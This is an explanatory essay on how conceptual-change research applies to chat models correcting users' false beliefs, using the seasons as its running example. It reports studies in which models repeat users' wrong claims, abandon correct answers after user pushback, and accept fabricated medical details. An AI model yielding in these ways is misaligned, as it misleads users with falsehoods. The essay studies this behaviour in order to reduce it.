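# Correcting users' misconceptions without sycophancy: what conceptual change research implies for AI models

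## Background: how chat models are trained and how belief change is measured

Chat models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to what a person types. People ask them for facts, but also for study plans, talks and reading lists, and some of those requests contain a false claim. The model can correct the claim, ignore it or go along with it. A model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is usually called sycophancy. Factual sycophancy is sycophancy about checkable claims, in which the model defers to a user's false claim more than the evidence warrants.

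Educational psychologists have studied how to correct false ideas for about four decades. A misconception is a false belief that a person uses to explain or predict things, as distinct from a gap in knowledge or a slip of the tongue. Conceptual change means revising what a person already understands rather than adding a new fact. According to de Bruin (2019), in *Debunking myths in medical education*, people find it harder to learn the right answer when they already hold a wrong one than when they know nothing, and simply telling them the right answer is not enough. Her evidence comes mostly from school pupils learning science, but there is no obvious reason why people reading a chat model's reply should be different.

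### How a chat model is made

Developers first train a large network to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a strong base model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then produces rambling text about governors, an executive order and calendar notes for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

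A chat model acquires most of its knowledge about the world by learning to predict text. Later training stages largely determine which parts of that knowledge appear in its answers, and in what tone.

Developers next train the base model on example replies. People write good answers to sample requests (today other models write many of them), and the model learns to answer requests by training to predict those answers. Preference training then pushes the model towards replies that people, or a model imitating them, rate above the alternatives. In the classic description, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues explain how they built OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors as labellers and used about 13,000 prompts for the example replies. For a further set of about 33,000 prompts, the labellers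 ranked several replies to the same prompt.

Rankings are slow and expensive to collect, so the team used them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a score estimating how much the labellers would like the reply. The team then trained the chat model by reinforcement learning, without labellers ranking the replies. The chat model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chat model from moving too far from its starting point during this training.

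Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's output to that of GPT-3, a model of the same size without this training, 85% of the time. On a test of truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT still made mistakes, including failing to notice false premises in a user's instructions. The score measures how much a labeller would like a reply on reading it, so it will reward agreement if labellers like agreement. It doesn't measure what the reader will believe a week later.

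Training has since grown from three steps to many rounds, according to Lambert. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. A newer method rewards the model for answers that a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code. But preference training remains in use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, finished training its R1 model with a stage that mixed checkable problems with preference-based reward models. When a user makes a false remark inside a request for something else, there is usually no reference answer to check the response against, so how a model handles the remark probably still depends a good deal on preference training.

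### The seasons as an example

Suppose a user in Europe is preparing a talk for her daughter's class. She asks for an activity to show that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun, but she doesn't ask whether that is true.

Many people share her belief. Atwood and Atwood (1996), in *Preservice Elementary Teachers’ Conceptions of the Causes of Seasons*, asked 49 trainee teachers to explain the seasons, once in writing and once aloud with models of the Earth and Sun. Only one person gave a scientific explanation in writing, and only one did so with the models. The most common error both times was to attribute the seasons to distance from the Sun. The error is understandable because, as Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) point out in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, anyone who has moved a hand towards a stove or a campfire has felt that closer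 means warmer.

The right explanation is the tilt of the Earth's axis. The axis leans about 23.45 degrees from upright, according to NOAA's *Why does Earth have Seasons?*, and points in the same direction all year. In June the northern half of the planet leans towards the Sun, so sunlight strikes it more directly and the days are longer. In December the southern half leans towards the Sun, which is why Australians have Christmas in summer. The Earth's distance from the Sun also varies by roughly 3%, from 91.4 million to 94.5 million miles according to NASA's *What Causes the Seasons?*. But the Earth is nearest the Sun in January, which is winter in Europe, so the claim is the wrong way round for a user there.

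An agreeing reply might be: "Lovely idea! Put a lamp slightly off-centre on the floor and have the children walk an oval around it. They will feel the warmth grow as they reach 'summer'." This reply is friendly and does exactly what she asked, but it would leave thirty children with the misconception.

A correcting reply might read: "The Earth is not nearer the Sun in summer; it is nearest in January. Summer comes because the Earth's axis is tilted, so for part of the year our half of the planet gets more direct sunlight and longer days. If distance were the cause, Australia would have summer when we do. For an activity, you could shine a torch straight down on a sheet of paper and then at a slant, and let the children compare how far the light spreads." The reply still gives her an activity, and it also contains an explicit refutation, which is a direct statement that her claim is false.

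### Four steps between knowing and lasting belief

For that second reply to do its work, four things have to happen, and each can fail while the others succeed.

The model must be able to identify the claim as false when asked about it directly. For example, it should answer no when asked whether summer happens because the Earth is nearer the Sun. This is easy for the seasons but may not be for an obscure point of anatomy or law.

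The reply must then contain the correction, and a model that knows the right answer may still leave it out. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) took 15 famous poems and checked that each of five chat models could name the poet. They then asked the models to analyze each poem while attributing it to someone else. The models frequently repeated the wrong name without comment. Claude 2, which could identify John Donne as the author of "Song", discussed it as a poem by Sylvia Plath after the user attributed it to her. Those models date from 2023, but newer models also sometimes fail to correct false claims. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a test of seven newer models in five languages, using requests much like the mother's, such as a student revising for an exam who wants search terms for a false statement, or a professor who wants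 papers about one. The models pushed back in some form in 65.3% of their replies.

The user must also take in the correction. In the same experiments, replies averaged 46.7 lines, two or three of which questioned the false statement. Much of this pushback was indirect, meaning that it hedged, qualified or offered an alternative without saying that the claim was false. A mother skimming the reply for an activity could easily miss a remark that distance is "only part of the picture".

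She must also still believe the correction later. *Belief regression* occurs when a false belief that had been corrected returns over time. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an earlier experiment in which working teachers read texts that refuted popular myths about education. The texts worked at first, but every effect had disappeared a month later. The teachers never became less inclined to use methods based on the myths.

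Most research on sycophancy measures only whether the model pushes back in its reply. A model could score perfectly on such a test and still leave its users' beliefs unchanged.

### How researchers measure a change of belief

Measuring what people believe afterwards takes a different kind of experiment, and education research has a standard design for it. Broughton, Sinatra and Reynolds used this design in *The Nature of the Refutation Text Effect* to study 85 undergraduates' beliefs about the seasons. In a pre-test, the students explained in their own words why summer is hotter than winter, drew the Earth with its axis and answered some multiple-choice questions. Without a pre-test, researchers can't tell who held the misconception to begin with. The students then read a page about the seasons and answered the same questions again (the immediate test). Fourteen days later they answered them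 a third time (the delayed test). The researchers counted the misconceptions in each student's written answers and drawings.

Each student read one of two randomly assigned pages. One was a refutation text, which states a misconception, says outright that it is wrong, and explains the correct account. The other was an ordinary textbook passage, read by the control group. The two pages differed only in their opening paragraph.

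Since both groups read the scientific explanation of the seasons, a difference between them points to the refutation itself. If the control group had read nothing, a difference would only have shown that reading about the seasons helps. *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* reports a trial with the same design, in which all the medical students read the right answer with an explanation and half of them also read a statement of the common error. For a chat model, the matching control would be a reply that explains axial tilt without mentioning the user's mistake. A control group also accounts for other influences on both groups during the study, such as participants looking up the answer after the first session.

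Delayed tests can reveal differences between teaching methods that earlier tests miss. Tsai and Chang (2005), in *Lasting Effects of Instruction Guided by the Conflict Map*, followed pupils from two ninth-grade classes in Taipei. One class had ordinary lessons on the seasons. The other had lessons that challenged the theory that seasons depend on Earth's distance from the Sun, using facts the theory cannot explain. A week later, 68% of the pupils interviewed from the ordinary class gave a scientific explanation, compared with 76% from the other class. The gap widened to 41% against 65% after two months, and 23% against 55% after eight months. The comparison is loose because the study interviewed about 25 pupils per class and assigned whole classes, rather than individual pupils, to each kind of lesson. Even so, the decline within the ordinary class is hard to dispute.

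There were early signs of some of that fall. In the first week, nine pupils in the ordinary class could say that the tilt causes the seasons but could not explain further. Two months later, only one of them still gave the scientific answer. This is why it helps to use a transfer question, which requires people to apply the corrected idea to a new case. One example is "Would a planet with a perfectly round orbit and a tilted axis have seasons?" The answer is yes, but someone who has only memorised the word "tilt" may well get it wrong.

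### Effect size

Different studies score beliefs on different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far individuals typically lie from their group's average, and the formula pools it across the two groups. Some papers report g, which is the same ratio with a small adjustment for small samples. The seasons experiment by Broughton and colleagues supplies the numbers for an example. These are average misconceptions per student, with standard deviations in brackets:

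| | Refutation text | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | 5.68 (1.62) | 6.00 (1.86) |
| Immediate test | 3.83 (1.87) | 4.87 (1.95) |
| Delayed test, 14 days | 3.71 (1.97) | 4.16 (1.90) |

On the immediate test, the refutation group had 1.04 fewer misconceptions than the control group. The pooled standard deviation is about 1.91, so d is 1.04 / 1.91, or about 0.54. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of the refutation text did better than about 70% of the control group. After 14 days, the gap had shrunk to 0.45 and d to about 0.23.

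The averages suggest that the gap between the groups narrowed because the control group improved, from 4.87 misconceptions to 4.16, though the data don't show why. The refutation group had no more misconceptions after two weeks than straight after reading, even though Broughton and colleagues write of students drifting back to their old misconceptions. Scores for the correct explanation did fall in both groups, so there was some forgetting. The refutation group had also started with 0.32 fewer misconceptions. Measured from the pre-test, its average fell by 1.97 and the control group's by 1.84, which is close to no difference. An effect size can shrink because the corrected group relapsed or because the other group caught up, and telling which happened requires each group's averages.

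The seasons are also hard to explain in a written correction. Chastenay (2025), in *A Refutation Video To Teach Seasons*, notes that refutation texts on this topic have had limited results, and suspects that a moving, three-dimensional arrangement is hard to convey on a page. Both texts in this experiment also wrongly listed the Earth's elliptical orbit as one of two causes of the seasons. In the refutation text, this error came just after a flat denial that distance from the Sun matters.

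## What a misconception is and why it persists

A mother who thinks that summer comes because the Earth is nearer the Sun can use this belief to explain a hot July, predict that a planet farther out will be colder, and plan a class activity. Her false belief is a misconception because she can use it in these ways.

Ignorance differs from a misconception because the student believes nothing that contradicts the correct information. Chi's *Three Types of Conceptual Change* (2008) describes a student who has never heard that the human heart has four chambers, or who can name the upper two (the atria) but not the lower two. A teacher can supply what is missing. But if a student thinks that the heart puts oxygen into the blood, the teacher has to replace that belief with the knowledge that the lungs do this.

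A slip is a wrong answer that the person would correct on rereading it, such as typing "July" for "January". Researchers tell slips from beliefs by asking more than once. In a study of eighth-grade pupils that Chi describes, a false idea about blood circulation counted only if a pupil expressed it more than once. A chat model often has only one sentence from the user to go on.

It is harder to say whether an isolated false fact is a misconception. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, use the example of the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. One user may have picked this up from a video and not know how a vaccine could cause infertility. If a model tells her that there is no evidence of a link, nothing else she believes has to change. Another user may think that the vaccine teaches the body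 to attack the placenta. He will expect vaccinated women to miscarry more often, and he may take a friend's miscarriage as confirmation. The second user has a misconception in the full sense. The first is a borderline case, because she doesn't use the claim to explain anything but might still use it to predict what an injection would do to her. The difference is probably one of degree, and depends on how much else the person uses the false claim to explain.

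A wrong model of the greenhouse effect is a clearer case. Carbon dioxide and some other gases warm the planet by absorbing heat on its way out from the Earth's surface. Suppose someone thinks instead that the planet is warming because a hole in the ozone layer lets in more sunlight. He will expect the warming to stop when the hole closes, and he will see little point in burning less coal. If an AI model tells him that carbon dioxide causes the warming, he can agree but keep his false explanation by concluding that carbon dioxide must cause the hole. Danielson and colleagues list the greenhouse effect, along with the safety of genetically modified food, among the single propositions on which researchers can reliably change people's minds. That may well be right for the claim that the greenhouse effect exists, but accepting that claim is a much smaller change than getting the mechanism right.

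Many researchers use the word "misconception" more loosely. Mason and Geller, in *Overcoming Science Misconceptions* (2025), apply it to any theory or idea that people believe but scientific evidence contradicts, including mistakes about isolated facts. So a high success rate in correcting "misconceptions" may partly reflect how many easily corrected ones a study included.

Disagreements over values are not misconceptions. A parent who thinks the state should never require vaccination holds a view that no measurement could disprove. If her reason is that vaccines cause infertility, a model can correct that belief and leave the conclusion to her.

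### Why contrary facts often change nothing

The best-known account of how people give up a misconception comes from four researchers at Cornell University, Posner, Strike and colleagues, in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982). They borrowed it from the philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos had argued that scientists don't drop a central idea at the first contrary result. They drop it when it keeps producing problems it can't solve and a rival looks able to solve them. Posner and colleagues thought students behave in much the same way. Sometimes students can fit new information into the concepts they have, which the paper calls assimilation. Often those concepts are inadequate, and students have to replace or reorganise them, which it calls accommodation. This second kind of change is unlikely, the paper argues, unless four conditions hold:

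1. The person is dissatisfied with her present idea. She has met puzzles that it can't solve and has lost faith that it ever will. For the distance theory of the seasons, one such puzzle is that Australians have summer at Christmas.
2. She finds the new idea intelligible. For the seasons, she must be able to picture a leaning axis that points the same way all year while the Earth goes round the Sun.
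3. She finds it plausible. It fits with other things she knows, such as the weakness of low evening sunlight, and it looks able to solve the puzzle.
4. She finds it fruitful, meaning that it opens up new questions and explains more than she asked. The tilt also accounts for long summer evenings and for the midnight sun in northern Norway.

The first condition is hard to meet. Posner and colleagues interviewed students and instructors from an introductory physics course about Einstein's special relativity, in which moving clocks run slow and moving rods shrink. One tutor on the course accepted the shrinking but thought it was a trick of perception. He said a person travelling with the rod had "a little more right to say what is really happening". He had learned to talk about the theory while keeping his belief that objects have fixed lengths. A student who was sure time runs at one rate everywhere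 read a derivation showing otherwise and decided the result didn't "really mean all that much".

People can reject an observation that conflicts with their beliefs, call it irrelevant, keep it separate from what they believe about everyday life, or reinterpret it until it fits. The mother, for example, might read about Australia's December summer and decide that Australia is just a hot country. An anomaly therefore causes dissatisfaction only if the person sees why it is one, thinks she has to reconcile it with her belief, cares about being consistent, and tries but fails to explain it away.

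These interviews illustrate the theory more than they test it, and it would be hard to show that all four conditions are necessary. But one of the paper's warnings applies directly to chat models. Students who lack the background to judge a new theory can accept it only on the authority of the book or the instructor. A user who accepts "it's the tilt" from a model may be in the same position, and the Taipei pupils who could name the tilt but not explain it may have been too.

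People can also end up with a blend of the old idea and the new one. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, studied how children make sense of being told that the Earth is round when the ground looks flat to them. Some described a flattened sphere. Others described a hollow sphere, with people living inside it according to *Understanding the earth*, a later summary of this research. Still others described two Earths, a flat one underfoot and a round one in the sky. Vosniadou and Brewer call such blends synthetic models. In their view, each model lets the child agree with adults while keeping a deeper assumption, and children understand that the Earth is a sphere only once they reinterpret that assumption.

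An obvious synthetic model of the seasons is that the tilt causes summer by bringing Europe nearer to the Sun. The mother could conclude this after reading that summer comes from the tilt. The fact about Australia wouldn't dislodge this model, because the southern half of the planet tilts towards the Sun in December. The fact that the Earth as a whole is nearest the Sun in January wouldn't dislodge it either, if she thinks the tilt matters more. To rule it out, a reply would have to add that the tilt changes a place's distance from the Sun by at most the width of the Earth, about 8,000 miles out of more than 91 million. On Vosniadou and Brewer's account, a good correction addresses what the user typed, the assumption that nearness causes the seasons, and the synthetic models that assumption is likely to produce.

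### How much of the belief has to change

The study of eighth-graders suggests that some false beliefs are easy to correct, though its numbers are small. Its 12 pupils held 31 stable false beliefs about the circulation, such as that all blood vessels have valves. After reading a text that directly contradicted these beliefs, they corrected 71% of them. Chi adds that pupils could also revise such beliefs when the text gave the right answer without mentioning the wrong one.

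Chi (2013), in *Two Kinds and Four Sub-Types of Misconceived Knowledge, Ways to Change It*, explains the difference by what is wrong in each case. A single false belief has the wrong value on the right dimension. For example, a pupil may know that an organ puts oxygen into the blood but name the wrong one.

A flawed mental model is a set of beliefs that fit together and give consistent but wrong answers. About half the students in Chi's studies thought that blood travels in one loop, from the heart to the body and back to the heart for more oxygen. Blood actually travels in two loops, one of them through the lungs. The 22 students who held the one-loop model each had between 5 and 35 correct beliefs about the circulation, which they had fitted into the wrong model. When they read that the right side of the heart pumps blood to the lungs, they could take this to mean that the lungs get oxygen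 delivered like any other organ, and not notice that the sentence contradicts their model. Still, five of eight such students reached the correct model after reading a text and explaining it to themselves as they went.

The distance theory of the seasons seems to be a flawed model that contains a false belief. The false belief, that the Earth is nearest the Sun in June, is simple to correct, because the Earth is nearest in January. The model, that distance makes the seasons, supports many predictions, and the mother may hold it alongside many true beliefs about orbits and day length. Chi suggests three ways to change such a model: refute enough of the beliefs in it, refute its core assumptions, or have the person compare a diagram of her own model with a diagram of the correct one. She knew of no study that had tried the second directly. She and two colleagues tested the third and found that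 college students who compared the diagrams learned more than students who only explained the correct diagram to themselves. A chat model could do something similar by setting out what each theory predicts for Sydney in December.

Other misconceptions are what Chi calls category mistakes, such as treating a process as a substance. Many people talk about heat and cold this way, as when someone says that coldness flows from the ice into the drink. If a model replies only that ice contains no coldness, the user may look for some other substance that it does contain. The user needs to hear that heat isn't a substance. Warmth depends on how fast molecules move, and the drink cools because its molecules pass energy to those in the ice.

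People can move an idea to a new category quite easily if they know it is in the wrong one and already have the right one. A child who knows about mammals can accept that a whale is one. But in processes such as diffusion, the overall pattern comes from the collisions of many molecules, with nothing directing them, and many students have no category for that kind of process. They have to learn one first, and a single chat reply probably can't teach it.

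Researchers would be reasoning in a circle if they called a belief a category mistake because it resists correction and then used the category to explain the resistance. Chi offers an independent test based on whether a sentence makes sense. "The glass is green" makes sense even when the glass is clear, while "the baseball game is green" is nonsense, so glass and games belong to different categories. By that test, the belief about the seasons is probably not a category mistake, because "the Earth is nearer the sun in June" makes sense even though it is false.

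### Whole theories or loose pieces

Chi and Vosniadou both assume that a person's wrong ideas form a fairly coherent whole. The education researcher Andrea diSessa argued instead that intuitive physics consists of many small pieces drawn from everyday experience, which people feel need no explanation. He called these pieces phenomenological primitives. "Closer means stronger" is a good candidate, since it works for stoves, lamps and loudspeakers. A person asked why summer is hot may apply it and conclude on the spot that the Earth must be closer to the sun. On this view, two people can give the same wrong answer even if one of them had no theory beforehand.

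Children's ideas about the Earth became a test case. Vosniadou and Brewer had relied on drawings and open questions, which leave much to the interviewer's interpretation. *Is the world round or flat?* reports a study in which 59 children aged 6 to 8 and 33 adults answered multiple-choice questions and chose from a set of solid models. Even the youngest children preferred the scientific answers. This casts doubt on the claim that children form and believe in their own models of a hollow or flattened Earth, although recognising the right answer is easier than producing it.

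Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) still hold that naive physics is a relatively coherent framework. But they say that learning science is slow and produces fragments, as well as synthetic ideas, as students add new facts to the old framework. This makes the dispute harder to settle, because both sides now expect people who have learned some science to give inconsistent answers. Özdemir and Clark (2007), in *An overview of conceptual change theories*, warn against caricaturing either side. Researchers who describe naive knowledge as a theory don't think children test hypotheses as scientists do, nor does the view that it consists of pieces imply that they combine at random.

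The choice affects how a model should correct someone. Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019), in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, note that on the view of knowledge as pieces, learners may not need to reject their intuitive ideas and can build them into something better. In replying to the mother, the model would then agree that being closer to a heat source makes you warmer, and say where that matters (Neptune is much colder than the Earth) and where it doesn't (the Earth's distance from the Sun hardly changes over the year). Next, it would offer a second everyday piece of knowledge, that a torch beam spreads out and weakens when it strikes the paper at a slant. It would still have to say that the Earth is not nearer the Sun in summer, because the idea that it is nearer is false whichever view of knowledge is right.

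### What happens to the old belief

Posner and colleagues wrote of a new conception displacing the old one. Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien, who study reading, assume in their Knowledge Revision Components framework (KReC) that the old belief never leaves. Danielson and colleagues set out how revision is then supposed to work:

1. Once a person has stored information in long-term memory, it stays there. The mother will always have the distance theory somewhere.
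2. Reading can reactivate it. A sentence about summer and the Sun may be enough, whether or not she wants the old idea back.
3. If she reads the old idea and the correct one close together, both become active in working memory, the small store of things a person can keep in mind at once. This is co-activation, and it gives her the chance to compare the two and notice that they conflict.
4. The two ideas compete for activation. As she connects the new one to more of what she knows, it becomes likelier to come to mind next time, and the old one less so.

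On this account, a reply should state the mother's claim, reject it and explain the tilt in neighbouring sentences. If axial tilt comes up only thirty lines below the class activity, she might never hold it and the distance theory in working memory at the same time. The explanation matters as much as the rejection because it connects the new idea to other knowledge.

Some of the support comes from story-reading experiments that Yazbec and colleagues describe. Readers learn that Mary is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years, and they slow down when she later orders a cheeseburger. In some versions, they have already read that Mary no longer worries about healthy food. In others, they have read that she lacked vitamins and her doctor told her to eat meat. Giving this cause reduces the slowdown more. This fits the idea that an explanation weakens old information, but the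 readers learned about Mary's diet only a minute or two earlier, whereas a person may have held a belief about the seasons for thirty years.

Shtulman and Valcarcel looked for old beliefs in people who had learned the science. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, gave 65 college students 200 statements and asked them to judge each one true or false as quickly as they could without losing accuracy. The statements covered ten fields, with equal numbers of four kinds. For astronomy, examples were:

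- "The moon revolves around the Earth" (true by intuition and by science)
- "The sun revolves around the moon" (false by both)
- "The sun revolves around the Earth" (true by intuition, false by science)
- "The Earth revolves around the sun" (false by intuition, true by science)

The first two kinds are consistent, because intuition and science give the same answer, and the last two are inconsistent. If learning the science had overwritten the intuition, the students should have found both sorts equally easy. They didn't. These are the results for five of the fields, with averages that weight all ten equally:

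| Field | Correct, consistent | Correct, inconsistent | Seconds, consistent | Seconds, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 3.46 | 3.70 |
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 3.53 | 4.13 |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 3.59 | 4.15 |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 3.80 | 3.97 |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 4.00 | 4.15 |
| All ten fields | 84% | 63% | 3.43 | 3.77 |

The difference in accuracy is weak evidence that old beliefs survive alongside new ones. Students who got only half the inconsistent statements about mechanics right may never have learned the mechanics, and so held only the misconception. The response times are stronger evidence, because students were still significantly slower on inconsistent statements in nine of the ten fields when Shtulman and Valcarcel dropped all the wrong answers. Some of the remaining correct answers will have been lucky guesses, and a few of the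 official answers are debatable. For example, the study marks "Fire is composed of matter" as false, but a flame is mostly hot gas. Still, such flaws are unlikely to have produced the same pattern in so many fields.

Scientific American reported that the larger experiment, which the pair published in 2012, used 150 students and again 200 statements. These students had taken more than three college courses in mathematics and science, according to Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction*, an account from their own college. They were slower and less accurate on inconsistent statements in all ten fields. Students with more expertise in a field also took longer over its inconsistent statements than students with less. This is easier to explain if the delay comes from having two answers to choose between than if it comes from not knowing the science.

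Other studies also suggest that intuitive theories persist after people learn the science. Shtulman and Valcarcel cite an experiment in which Yale biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as living things than at classifying animals. In another, adults with Alzheimer's disease, unlike healthy adults of the same age, endorsed explanations that young children also favour, such as that rain exists so that plants and animals have water to drink. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (2016) reports signs of intuitive theories in older adults more than four decades after they learned the science. In *When do rich and noisy experiences yield one memory representation or two?* (2026), Shtulman suggests that people store the two accounts separately because they acquire them at different times and for different purposes. For example, people watch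 the Sun go down and later learn at school that the Earth turns.

A professor who hesitates before calling a plant alive is still sure that it is. Coexistence in this sense means that the old idea still comes to mind and the person has to reject it, even if she has completely changed what she would say she believes. The mother could be fully persuaded about the tilt and still find the distance theory intuitive whenever she warms her hands at a stove. Coexistence may be one reason for belief regression.

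### Where the accounts disagree about the reply

If old ideas survive a successful correction, the correction needs follow-up. Potvin (2017), in *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching*, concludes that teachers should "stop the war on misconceptions" and give more weight to whether a change lasts. For a chat model, that would mean bringing up the tilt again when the mother returns next week for a quiz. Posner and colleagues also expected change to be slow, with "many false starts and mistakes", but they thought this was because a learner takes time to see what a new theory implies. On their account, the follow-up should apply the idea to new cases, and repeating it would add little.

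They also disagree about the role of conflict. For Posner and colleagues, a person must become dissatisfied with her belief, so a reply should show her what the belief can't explain. In KReC, it matters more that she has both ideas in mind and sees that they clash, which simply telling her that the Earth is nearest the sun in January might achieve. Mason and Geller mention both mechanisms and do not try to separate them. A text that states the error and rejects it will usually trigger both, so its success can't show which one changed the belief. Chi's pupils dropped some false beliefs after reading a text that never mentioned them, so they may have needed neither an explicit denial nor much discomfort.

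The largest practical disagreement is over what the mother already believes, and a model could learn something about this by asking her when Australia has summer. If she says June, she is applying the distance theory consistently, and she can see from her answer where it fails. If she says December, she already knows a fact that contradicts her explanation but has never connected the two.

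## When a model yields to a false belief, and when that is sycophancy

Suppose the mother reads that the Earth is nearest the Sun in January and types back, "Are you sure? I think it's June." If the model now agrees with her, it abandons a correct answer because of her opinion alone, which is factual sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) limits the term to claims that the model would otherwise recognise as false. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* gives an example. If someone asks a chatbot whether the film *Good Will Hunting* has a scene that refers to Adolf Hitler, it will most likely answer, correctly, that it doesn't. After a nudge from the user, many chatbots agree that the scene exists and describe it.

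Shapira and colleagues judge a change of answer by the support the user offered at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. By this standard, a model yields too much when it drops a well-supported answer for a bare guess, even if the guess is correct, but does nothing wrong when it accepts a false answer because of a misprint in a good textbook.

A model can give the same reply without being sycophantic. If the mother had pasted in an observatory's table of distances, the model might be right to change its answer. This would be justified in-context updating, which means revising an answer based on information given during the conversation. People depend on in-context updating whenever they tell a model about something that happened after its training.

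The model may also have had no firm answer to give up. It might date the opening of a small town's bridge to 1932 one day and 1931 the next. If it settles on 1931 because the user suggests that year, her opinion has influenced a guess, and the underlying problem is the model's lack of knowledge.

A model can also accept a false premise without judging it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, sent five models medical requests that misstated how equivalent drugs are related. Some models complied every time, although they had the information needed to identify the requests as illogical. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which each fictional patient case contained one made-up disease, symptom or medical test. The models often repeated the made-up detail and explained it confidently.

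It is hard to tell from a single reply whether silent acceptance is sycophancy, because a user's belief can show in how she frames a request. One test would be to put the same false premise in a document that nobody vouches for. If the model still accepts it, the model is failing to check the premise, and the user's belief has little to do with it. The mother gets the wrong activity whether the cause is sycophancy or a failure to check.

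Flattery about a user's poem or her conduct in a quarrel doesn't count as factual sycophancy, because there is usually no fact to check. It may also work differently inside the model. Shapira and colleagues altered the internals of two models, which made them defer less to users on facts, but found no consistent effect on flattery.

### How far a user's word should move a model

Bayes' rule sets out how much an assertion should change a belief:

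posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before the user says anything. The likelihood ratio is how much likelier the user would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. With C for "the claim is true" and A for "the user asserts it", the rule is:

P(C | A) / P(not C | A) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(A | C) / P(A | not C)]

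In the bridge example, the model favours 1932 and gives 1931 a 30% chance, so the prior odds for 1931 are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A user who lives in the town says it was 1931. Suppose that 80% of residents who name a year would say 1931 if that were right, and 10% would say it if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 8, the posterior odds are about 3.4, and the chance of 1931 rises to 77%. The model should now say that 1931 is probably right. If the user adds that she is reading the date off a plaque, the two percentages might be 95% and 1%, and the chance rises to 98%. Sticking to 1932 would then be a mistake, even if it made the model look independent.

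When a user states a common misconception about the seasons, that is poor evidence that it is true. Suppose the model gives the claim that the Earth is nearest the Sun in June one chance in 100,000. Many people believe this, so many would say it whether or not it was true. If 60% would say it when it is true and 40% when it is false, hearing it multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance to only about 1.5 in 100,000.

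A user who repeats a claim gives the model almost no new evidence, because someone who believed it a minute ago would say it again whether or not it was true. Asking "Are you sure?" also adds little evidence, though it may be a good reason for the model to check its answer.

Nobody can fill in these numbers for most real conversations. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule only as a standard for judging whether a change was warranted, and they cite earlier work in which models' answers often departed from it. They also leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise, which depends partly on the stakes.

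### Deference to experts, textbooks and tools

Shapira and colleagues argue that models revise their answers in response to claims from many sources, and more so when a claim looks well supported. In their view, factual sycophancy is one way this general process can go wrong. They think the usual explanation, that models learn to agree with people because they are trained for people's approval, overstates the user's role.

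Researchers gave hard multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They kept the questions each model answered correctly, then added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model found most plausible. They attributed this claim to the user, a friend, a professor, a standard textbook or a lookup tool. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record, such as being right 90% of the time rather than 20%. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the professor.

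Bayes' rule justifies some of this deference. Suppose a question has ten options and a source that is right 90% of the time spreads its errors evenly over the others. When the source names an option, the likelihood ratio for that option over any other is 0.9 / (0.1 / 9), or 81. A model that gives its own answer a 90% chance and the source's answer 5% should switch, because the odds go from 18 to 1 against the source's answer to 4.5 to 1 in its favour. If the source is right only 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.25, and the model should keep its own answer. So a model that adopts a wrong answer from a reliable source may have reasoned correctly from the evidence it had.

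More worryingly, a user's report of what a tool had returned swayed most of the models nearly as much as the tool itself did. A user who types "NASA's website says June" may get more agreement than one who says "I think it's June", even if she has misread the page. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports something similar in medicine, where models are likely to repeat a false claim if it appears in, say, a physician's note.

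To test for approval-seeking more directly, Shapira and colleagues told the models who would see the answer. In one condition, the user would see it and could reply, and in the other, only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The researchers checked that the models understood who would see the answer and could use that information in a separate task, so the models had not simply ignored the instruction.

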